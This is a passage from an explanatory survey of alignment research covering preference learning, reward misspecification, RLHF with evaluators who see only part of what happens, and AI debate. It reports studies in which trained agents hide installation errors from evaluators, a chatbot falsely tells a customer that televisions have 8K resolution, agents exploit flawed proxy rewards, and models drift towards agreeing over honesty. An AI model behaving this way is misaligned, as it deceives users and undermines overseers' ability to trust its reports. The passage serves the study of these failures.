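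The learner therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the learner does for Maya, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

When several theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function, and find that choosing the simplest pair does not help identify the true one. Applying the planner to the reward function in any candidate pair yields Maya's policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pair in which she wants nothing and acts from habit takes only a few more instructions than the policy, which makes it about as simple as a pair can be. Adding two minus signs to a program for the true pair turns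 it into a program for the exact opposite pair, as in the table's first and last rows, so those two pairs are about equally simple.

A realistic account of a person is probably much longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include facts like these. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. Their results on simplicity hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, though the point about opposites requires little more than a language in which a minus sign is short.

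Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that learning preferences is hopeless. A friend who hears Maya complain about being unfit will guess that she would like to go to the gym, and most people would agree. They infer from such agreement that people share "normative assumptions" about what others want and what counts as rational, and that these assumptions did not come from observing behaviour alone. A designer has to build assumptions of this kind into the learner, and they may be wrong.

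### Departures that do no harm

Skalse and Abate work out how far a person can depart from each of the three models before the learner infers the wrong reward function. They assume that the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward function that perfectly explains the person's behaviour under its model of how people choose. The learned reward function matches the true one in a weak sense if both have the same best policies, and in a strong sense if both rank all policies in the same order.

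| Assumed model | Departures that leave the best policies right | Departures that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong $\alpha$ |

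The optimality model fails easily because almost any behaviour is optimal under some set of preferences. If Maya prefers tea but takes coffee by mistake one day in a hundred, a learner that assumes optimality must conclude that she likes coffee exactly as much as tea.

A Boltzmann learner would handle that mistake well, but it can still rank options wrongly. Suppose tea is worth 10 to Maya, coffee 9 and water 0, and that from habit she takes her favourite 60% of the time, her second choice 30% and her last choice 10%. With $\beta=1$, the learner infers that coffee is worth 0.69 less than tea and water 1.79 less. It correctly identifies tea as the best drink. But it ranks a machine that serves tea 70% of the time and water otherwise above one that always serves coffee, because it estimates that the first machine is worth only 0.54 less than tea on average. The first machine is actually worth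 an average of 7 to Maya, and the second is worth 9.

Comparing the learner's predictions with Maya's choices would not reveal this, because the learner predicts her choices among the three drinks perfectly. The same is true throughout Skalse and Abate's analysis, because they consider only reward functions that fit the data exactly.

### A discount factor that is slightly wrong

All three models also contain a discount factor and transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that if either is wrong by any amount, the learner is no longer guaranteed to find the best policies. They presumed that a nearly right discount factor would still lead to a nearly right reward function, but left the question open.

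Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, used a measure of distance between reward functions to study how a wrong model affects the learned reward function. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate proved that if the assumed discount factor is wrong, however slightly, the learned reward function can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one in any environment where actions make a difference. The same holds for wrong transition probabilities. In both cases, the learned reward function can be as far from the true one as a reward function picked at random.

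For example, suppose Maya now stops at the gym on some evenings. Stopping takes 8 units of effort immediately and brings a benefit of 10 at the next step, while going straight home is worth 0. Her discount factor is 0.9, so stopping is worth −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1. If she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$, she stops 73% of the time.

The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95. It accepts any effort $c$ and benefit $b$ for which $-c+0.95b=1$, and every such pair predicts that Maya stops 73% of the time.

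| Inferred effort | Inferred benefit | Value of stopping at 0.95 | Value of stopping at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 18 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 37 | 40 | 1 | −1 |
| 94 | 100 | 1 | −4 |

If the learner settles on either of the last two rows, a robot that plans for Maya with her real discount factor will drive her straight home. A smaller error in the discount factor can still flip the recommendation, but only with more extreme rewards. The inferred benefit must exceed 1 divided by the error, which is 20 for an error of 0.05, 100 for an error of 0.01 and 1,000 for an error of 0.001.

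Wrong probabilities cause a similar problem. Suppose the gym is empty half the time and crowded otherwise, but the learner believes it is empty 60% of the time. Rewards of 11 for an empty gym and −14 for a crowded one fit Maya's behaviour, because stopping has an expected value of 1 under the learner's belief. At the real probabilities, the same rewards give stopping an expected value of −1.5.

Skalse and Abate also consider people whose behaviour differs slightly from the model for any reason. For every continuous human model, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, they prove that an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can lead the learner to a reward function almost opposite to the true one. The simplest example is a person who barely cares which of two options they get. If the options differ in value by 0.02, a Boltzmann-rational person picks the better one 50.5% of the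 time, and a shift of one percentage point makes the learner infer the opposite preference. The theorem also holds when all reward functions have the same size, so the problem isn't limited to people who barely care, for whom the error would be harmless. A large reward function can consist mostly of negative and positive rewards that cancel out, such as an effort of 94 and a discounted benefit of 95, leaving only a small part that affects choices.

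These theorems cover the worst case. They show that a very bad reward function can fit the data, but not that a learner would choose it. A designer who knows that no gym visit brings a benefit above 15 can exclude the last three rows of the table. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the reward functions in this way, but note that the true one must be among those that remain, which is the realizability condition applied to preferences.

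### When a better human model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they too begin with a negative result. When actions are continuous, they can always construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, but whose most likely actions lead the learner to infer preferences far from the person's real ones. This person deviates from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan consider such a case unlikely in practice and look for conditions that rule it out.

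Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that define the true reward function, $\tilde\theta$ the learner's estimate, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the policy that the human model predicts. Under their conditions,

$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb E_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

The right-hand side averages the KL divergence over the situations that the person encounters. The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this condition requires that if raising some reward has made an option less attractive to a person, raising it further does not make the option attractive again. Under this condition, halving the human model's error halves the bound on the squared error in the reward.

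Hong and colleagues also prove that the divergence grows at most linearly with an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, though the constants can be enormous. For Maya's two actions and rewards of up to 10, their formula limits the divergence to 400 nats, but the actual divergence is about 0.02. The result shows that the error shrinks as the human model improves, but the bound is too loose to show its size.

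The experiments simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, were short-sighted, or were still learning the task. They also included recordings of ten volunteers playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The volunteers often misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. In every case, the reward error fell as the human model got closer to the real behaviour, with no sign that a small modelling error caused a disaster.

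The two groups reach different conclusions largely because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases. It is false for Maya, since every row of the table fits equally well. But if the learner already knows that stopping takes her 8 units of effort, only the benefit is unknown, and the wrong discount factor leads to a small error, an estimate of 9.5 instead of 10. Hong and colleagues' experiments were similar, since each had a single unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad.

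They also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between the numbers that define two reward functions. By that measure, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same action are almost identical, even though they lead to opposite choices.

So the hopeful result is relevant to a designer who already knows most of the reward function, while the pessimistic one is relevant to a designer who wants to learn what someone values from scratch. Hong and colleagues warn that a designer who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could get "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

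Other experiments suggest that the common mistake of assuming Boltzmann rationality also harms learning. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases. A learner that knew the type of bias sometimes learned more from a biased person than from a rational one. A learner that always assumed Boltzmann rationality did much worse, and this assumption affected the results far more than which bias the person had. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to notice. The Boltzmann learner concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

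### What optimisation does with a slightly wrong reward

If a learned reward function is within $\epsilon$ of the true one for every possible outcome, a system that picks the outcome with the highest learned reward gets a true reward at most $2\epsilon$ below the best possible. But a reward function learned from data is usually accurate only on average, for outcomes like those in the data, and it may leave out things that people care about.

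*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that omit some of what a person values. In its model, a person's utility increases with each of several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The robot's objective is a proxy for that utility and includes only some of the attributes. In the paper's example, a system recommends content, and utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and quality in the proxy, because well-being is very hard to measure.

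Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 and the other two attributes start at 7, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The proxy is then at 10 and can still grow, so the system continues until revenue and quality are at 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

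The loss is limited here because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove exactly when the loss has no limit. They require that, for any level of utility, the possible states of the world that are at least that good form a bounded set, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level.

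One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing anything that the proxy omits. Every gain is then real, but there may be few of them. The recommender, starting from 1, 1, 7 and 7, could not improve anything. The designers would also have to know what the proxy omits.

People could also keep updating the proxy, or stop the robot in time, for instance when all four attributes reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. If the robot can waste resources, the safest course in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. They also assume that people can see the whole state of the world, including the community well-being that the designers could not measure. A robot could instead remain unsure of the objective and so defer to people, but this too depends on a model of people.

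*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that including every attribute is not enough either. Suppose a restaurant's owner values each unit of meals served twice as much as each unit of customer satisfaction, and the AI system managing the kitchen has the weights reversed. If the two must add up to 10, the owner would choose 10 units of meals, worth 20, but the system chooses 10 units of satisfaction, worth 10. If their squares must add up to 100 instead, the system's choice is worth 17.9 to the owner, against a best possible 22.4. How much the owner loses from the wrong weights therefore depends on which combinations are possible. The paper also proves that a proxy can include all the right attributes and still lead to the worst of the combinations in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse, as happens in the first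 restaurant case.

They also consider proxies that agree with human values almost everywhere. In their example, an AI system controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. If a proxy matches the first three values exactly but gives the crash a value of 1, the system will cause the crash. With 20 switches, there are more than a million settings, and a proxy that is wrong about just one of them could lead to the same result. Cross and colleagues prove that when outcomes vary continuously, no limit on how often a proxy is wrong can exclude such a case, because the range of outcomes it overrates can be as narrow as necessary.

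These proofs show that disastrous proxies exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues describe the proxy in their continuous proof as not particularly natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Still, a test that samples settings at random would almost never find one bad setting in a million, while a system that searches for the highest value would find it. The planner that picked the cheapest of thousands of power-grid schedules found the errors in its world model in the same way.

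Cross and colleagues suggest designs that optimise less, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from, say, the best 1% of options. With 20 switches, a quantilizer would cause the crash about once in 10,000 choices, but it would also usually miss the best setting.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and a video game. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In one traffic simulation, the true reward was for a short average commute and the flawed reward was for a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars onto a motorway, which slightly slowed the motorway traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the motorway traffic moving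 and raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

In four of the five cases, the change came suddenly at a certain level of capability, so an overseer who extrapolated from weaker agents would not have expected it. More capable agents did not always do harm, though. In the video game, when the proxy rewarded surviving without shooting, more capable agents flew more skilfully and also scored more points.

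### Learning the biases, or training people to fit the model

Designers can try to make the human model more accurate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews models with known biases built in, such as a dislike of risk, or hyperbolic discounting, in which people are especially impatient about short delays. These models reduce errors from biases that psychologists have already described. A learner can also try to infer the biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 using a person's behaviour on several similar tasks, but concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that data alone cannot separate a bias from a preference. If a researcher tells the learner what people wanted in some of the tasks, the learner can work out their biases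 in those tasks, but it must assume that the same biases apply elsewhere.

A designer could also try to make people's choices fit the model, for instance by teaching them the assumed formula before they compare two answers, or by rewording the question. The aim would be to change how people express their preferences without changing what they want. But if the training also shifted what people wanted, the learner could not detect the change, because their choices would fit its model either way. Such training also cannot help people judge events they did not see.

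People's understanding of each other is limited, so a large language model trained on their writing may not have learned a realistic model of how they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that researchers discovered many biases only recently, which suggests that people have a poor intuitive grasp of them. The language model may share these blind spots, and a person who checks its inferences might then find them convincing even when they are wrong.

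## Human feedback from evaluators who see only part of what happened

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons and then train an AI system to produce outputs the reward model scores highly. The comparisons show what people value only if people know what they are comparing. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer usually hasn't seen the web pages the chatbot read or the commands it ran. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball.

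### What training maximises

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn this problem into a formal model. A history $\vec s$ is a sequence of states with a true return $G(\vec s)$. The evaluator sees only the observations $\vec O(\vec s)$ and forms a belief $B$, which gives a probability to each history that might lie behind them. The evaluator then judges the observations by the average return under that belief. Standard RLHF treats this judgement as if it were about the history itself, so it learns

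$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\sum_{\vec s'}B(\vec s'\mid\vec O(\vec s))\,G(\vec s').$$

Training should maximise $J(\pi)$, the average of $G$ over the histories that a policy $\pi$ produces. Instead it maximises $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. The two are equal if the evaluator sees everything. They are also equal if the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows both the environment and the system's exact policy, because they could then work out the average return without watching, but real evaluators have to guess what the system tends to do.

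Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators follow the Boltzmann formula for noisy choice, applied to their beliefs about what happened. They call this assumption optimistic because real people also make other mistakes.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error of a history is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which $G$ exceeds $G_{\text{obs}}$, or zero. Let $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ be the averages of these errors under a policy. Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

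- A policy shows deceptive inflation if $\bar E^+(\pi)>\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)>J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It looks better to the evaluator, and the evaluator overrates it more.
- A policy shows overjustification if $\bar E^-(\pi)<\bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The evaluator underrates it less, but it achieves less.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a hypothetical doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

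They prove that when RLHF selects a policy that is best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $J$, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy that is best by $J$ but not by $J_{\text{obs}}$. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

In one example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for installing graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also install CUDA with a setting that discards error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 6. Evaluators read only the log. If the log shows that the drivers were installed and contains nothing about CUDA, the agent either stopped after installing them or hid a failure.

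Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and evaluators who see such a log think a hidden failure is 50% likely. They value the log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. An agent that hides errors produces either this log or a visible success worth 11, so it looks worth 4.5 on average but is really worth 3. The table also shows a second case, in which the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and evaluators think a hidden failure is 90% likely.

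| What the agent does after the drivers | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF selects the agent that hides errors, which is called deceptive inflation. In the second, the best agent would stop, but stopping looks like a concealed failure to evaluators. RLHF therefore selects an agent that attempts the installation, even though it will almost certainly fail, and logs the result. This is called overjustification.

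More suspicious evaluators would solve the first problem. Once they think a hidden failure is more than 83% likely, logging errors looks better than hiding them. But the same suspicion causes the second problem, so no level of distrust works for every task.

### Harm moves to where the evaluator cannot see

If the agent in the first case discarded its error messages at random in 1% of installations, the evaluators' limited view would cause an average loss of 0.005. Training makes the agent discard them every time, which raises the average loss to 0.5.

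The loss can be much larger if hidden failures do more damage. Suppose the penalty for a hidden failure is 25 instead of 6, perhaps because other software then relies on the missing package. Evaluators who think a hidden failure is 25% likely still get an agent that logs its errors and is worth 3.5. Evaluators who put the chance at 15% get an agent that hides its errors, which they value at 4.1 although its true value is −6.5. The switch happens at exactly 20%, so a small change in what evaluators believe can lower the agent's true value by 10. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated feedback in this environment, the agents switched where the formula predicted.

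So the harm appears all at once when the evaluators' error crosses the threshold, rather than growing in proportion to the error. Beyond the threshold, the agent uses the blind spot whenever it can. A developer who tracked average ratings would see them rise from 3.5 to 4.1 and conclude that the agent had improved.

### Correcting for what evaluators believe

If developers knew the belief $B$, they could look for a return function that explains the feedback given that belief. Lang and colleagues work out how much this would reveal. Even with unlimited comparisons, the feedback determines the true return only up to a constant, which doesn't matter, and a set of possible changes that they call the ambiguity:

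$$\ker\mathbf B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma.$$

Here $\mathbf B$ is the table of the evaluator's beliefs, and $\Gamma$ turns rewards for states into returns for histories. A change to the return belongs to the ambiguity if some reward function could produce it and it averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes. If the ambiguity contains only zero, developers can recover the true return.

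In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding error messages, so the feedback leaves the reward for each kind of success ambiguous. Both are really worth 10, but if evaluators consider them equally likely, a reward of 20 for success with errors discarded and 0 for ordinary success would produce the same feedback. Under that reward, hiding errors is worth 8 in the first case and logging them is worth −1.5. An agent trained on that reward would hide errors even though the model of the evaluators was perfect.

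In another of their examples, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for it. A silent log can mean either that NumPy installed successfully or that the agent never tried to install it, but the other possible logs determine the missing values, so no ambiguity remains. Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated evaluators in four settings, two for each example. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected version found it in three. The corrected version failed in the first case from the table, where the agent still hid errors. It succeeded in the second case despite a remaining ambiguity, which they attribute to luck.

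Developers will never know anyone's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity and the assumed beliefs differ from the real ones by at most a sufficiently small $\rho$, the inferred return $\tilde G$ satisfies

$$\|\tilde G-G\|\le\rho\,\|G\|\,Q,$$

where $Q$ depends only on the evaluator's true beliefs. In this setting harm does grow gradually with the error in the model. But $Q$ can be enormous if the beliefs barely distinguish between outcomes. Suppose one kind of log makes evaluators 50% sure of a hidden failure and another makes them 52% sure, and a hidden failure is worth 15 less than a success. They will value the second log 0.3 lower. If the developers' model has 49% for the second log in place of 52%, the same feedback implies that a hidden failure is worth 30 more than a success.

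### Beliefs about features

In their follow-up, Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security hole, since an evaluator who reads a log doesn't assign a probability to every possible history of the computer. The true return is the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by how much the evaluator likes that feature. The feedback is the same sum, calculated with the strengths the evaluator believes are present.

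In one of their examples, an evaluator misses a security hole in a valid program. Suppose validity is worth 5 and a security hole −20, so the evaluator rates the program 5. A system that assumes the evaluator noticed everything will infer that security holes are worth 0. A system that accounts for the missed hole can't infer from this rating whether holes are good or bad, and further ratings won't help if the evaluator never notices a hole. But if the evaluator notices a hole in another valid program and rates that program −15, this system can infer the correct value of −20 and apply it to the holes the evaluator missed.

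Evaluators therefore don't have to detect every flaw. Their beliefs about the examples only need to differ in enough ways to separate the features, which requires them to notice each relevant kind of flaw at least sometimes. They will never notice a kind of flaw that they can't understand.

The correction also requires knowing which flaws the evaluators missed. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by showing that developers can use a different model if it leaves no ambiguity and can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model. One version of the model would represent what happened, and a second what the evaluator believes. To give the second version the evaluator's blind spots, developers might show it only what the evaluator saw, prompt it to think like a typical human evaluator,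 or use a less capable copy from earlier in training.

Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. They report no experiments, and they leave open what happens if the second version matches the evaluator only approximately. If the second version detected the security hole that the evaluator missed, the system would again infer from the evaluator's rating that holes are harmless.

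### Asking for feedback after the consequences

Developers can also try to show evaluators more, instead of modelling what they fail to see. They can have a second AI system argue against the first, or wait for the results before asking for a rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies delayed ratings for chatbots that give advice. When a customer rates shopping advice at the end of a conversation, the rating depends on how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating.

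Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation uses an AI model to simulate what the customer does next and what results. The evaluator sees this outcome before giving feedback. The simulation may be wrong, but it does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer about the product, so the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by lying.

Liang and colleagues tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products and the customer could not. The researchers scored the result as 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product bought failed to meet the customer's requirement, and otherwise as the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A large language model played the customers and provided the feedback for training.

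As training on immediate feedback continued, the chatbot's satisfaction rating rose while its true score fell below zero. In one conversation, this chatbot falsely told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots trained in each way. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after they learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item.

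| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why immediate ratings are a poor way to detect harm. People rated the two chatbots about equally, though one left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

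This is good evidence for hindsight where the outcome is easy to check, as with a television's resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages. If the simulation leaves out a fault that appears after two years, evaluators can't penalise the chatbot for recommending a television with that fault. Although the chatbot can't change the simulation's results by persuasion, it can steer customers towards products that the simulation overrates, much as a planner exploits errors in a world model. Hindsight can also miss the harm of not buying something. In the study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so someone whom the chatbot had talked out of buying a suitable television would not have found out that it was suitable.

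### When the user is wrong about the environment

A user has to write a reward function before seeing any results. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, consider a system that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the system can do nothing afterwards. The supervisor wants the safe state but has the switches mixed up.

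The supervisor is mistaken about which switch leads to the safe state, so they will accept a reward function only if it favours the wrong switch. One that favours the right switch will look like a mistake to them. A method that perfectly inferred the reward function the supervisor had in mind would therefore send the system to the unsafe state.

The example depends on Mechergui and Sreedharan's choice to attach rewards to taking an action in a state. No action is possible in the two final states, so the reward can only favour one switch or the other. If the supervisor could reward arrival in the safe state, a system that knew what the switches did would press the right one. Their theorem shows that in some cases no reward function is both acceptable and effective, but not that such cases are common.

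They conclude that a system should try to satisfy the user's expectations, such as reaching one state and avoiding another, because these still make sense when the user is wrong about how the environment works. Their algorithm uses the reward function to infer possible expectations and then asks the user about them. This still requires a model of how people turn expectations into rewards.

### When the system is wrong about the feedback

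Imperfect feedback does more damage if the AI system also misinterprets it. Xu and colleagues analyse an agent whose model cannot represent a user who likes both honesty and agreement. An agent with a correct model becomes honest whenever evaluators approve of honesty more often than of agreement. If the agent has the faulty model instead, honesty is the only stable outcome when evaluators approve of honesty more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time.

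Suppose evaluators who can check the facts approve of honesty 80% of the time and of agreement 40% of the time. Then even the agent with the faulty model becomes honest. If the evaluators can't check the facts, they may approve of agreement 60% of the time, and an agent that starts out agreeing keeps agreeing, as in the earlier example. If evaluators approve of honesty and agreement each less than half the time, the agent switches back and forth, because trying one makes the other look better. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models reproduced the predicted patterns, and that behaviour was safe only within narrow ranges of rewards.

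The formula also suggests a remedy. With approval rates of 80% for honesty and 60% for agreement, the agent moves towards honesty if it already answers honestly more than 25% of the time, and towards agreement otherwise. A developer could force it to answer honestly in, say, 30% of conversations until it had learned that honest answers are approved more often. If the approval rate for agreement rose to 70%, the developer would need to force honest answers in more than 40% of conversations, and one who still used 30% would end up with an agent that agreed whenever it had the choice.

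## Debate: what the proofs assume about the judge

An evaluator who overlooks a security hole might notice it if a second AI system pointed it out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this idea into a training game. Two AI systems see the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

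In one example, two AI systems advise the judge on a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only these few statements, not everything about both places. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, both systems do best by being honest, even about questions that the judge could never answer alone.

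### Settling a large question with a small one

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below a million. The correct answer is 78,498, but Alice says 78,500. She must then say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob says which, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime, instead of checking a million numbers.

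A fast judge can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check, if one AI system gives an answer with evidence. Irving and colleagues prove that debate extends this to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in board games of limited length. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power, and that the judge is an algorithm that always applies its rule correctly.

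Real AI systems have limited computing power, which can help a dishonest debater. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time, so Bob may know that Alice's conclusion is wrong without being able to say which step fails. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a protocol in which Bob instead estimates the probability that each of Alice's steps is true. This avoids the problem for arguments whose conclusion does not change when those probabilities shift slightly. A person must still answer the simple questions at the end.

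### One wrong answer at the bottom of the tree

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) separates this person from the rest of the calculation. The person is an oracle, $H$, that answers questions. The verifier, $M$, is a set of instructions for consulting $H$ many times and combining the answers. For example, using $M$ to count the primes below a million would require a question to $H$ about every number in that range. Running $M$ in full is impractical, so debate is meant to reach the same result with far fewer questions. The proofs show that debate agrees with $M$, but they assume that $M$ gives the right answer when real people answer the questions.

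This assumption can fail. For example, Alice and Bob debate whether there is more than one prime from 88 to 95. The answer is no, because 89 is the only prime in that range. But the judge believes, as many people do, that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13.

| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 88 to 95 | 1 | 2 |
| 88 to 91 | 1 | 2 |
| 90 to 91 | 0 | 1 |
| 91 | 0 | 1 |

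Bob objects correctly at every step, and the judge still sides with Alice. Running $M$ in full would not help, because the judge would answer all eight questions and still count two primes. The debate reproduces $M$ perfectly, but one wrong answer out of eight reverses the result.

If the judge's errors were random, $M$ could remove them by asking again. Suppose 11 people independently answer whether 91 is prime, and each gets it wrong by accident 20% of the time. The majority is then wrong about 1.2% of the time. If instead 80% of people believe that 91 is prime, the majority of 11 is wrong 98.8% of the time, and asking more people makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

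Some proofs include this averaging. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a 2024 protocol in which the verifier settles a disputed step by averaging many independent answers. The number of answers grows with the square of $K$, a measure of how sensitive the final result is to small errors along the way. Even with $K=1$, the proof requires tens of millions of answers to one question.

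Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several judges might be better than a single judge. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris proposes juries for the same reason but warns that they can amplify errors when the jurors share a bias. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that larger panels of similar AI judges did not correct a mistake that most of the panel shared.

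### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

Irving's 2025 post replaces the assumption of a reliable judge with a weaker one. It assumes that people answer at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions wrongly, without assuming that anyone knows which ones. If $\mu$ is the distribution that determines how much each question counts, the assumption is

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(H \text{ answers } x \text{ wrongly}\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

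Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. An extra rule lets Bob choose a set of questions, making up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions under $\mu$, and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers he likes.

Suppose the judge mistakes 51, 57, 87 and 91 for primes and is right about every other number from 1 to 100. If $\mu$ gives these 100 numbers equal weight and $\varepsilon$ is 5%, Bob can overrule the judge on up to five of them. Once he overrules the judge on 91, Alice can no longer win by claiming two primes from 88 to 95.

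But Bob may also replace correct answers. If Alice truthfully claims that there is at least one prime from 88 to 95, he can overrule the judge on both 89 and 91, and she loses. She does better to claim that there are more than 10 primes from 1 to 100, because the judge would count 29 and Bob can remove only five of them. With perfect play and unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors of size $\varepsilon$.

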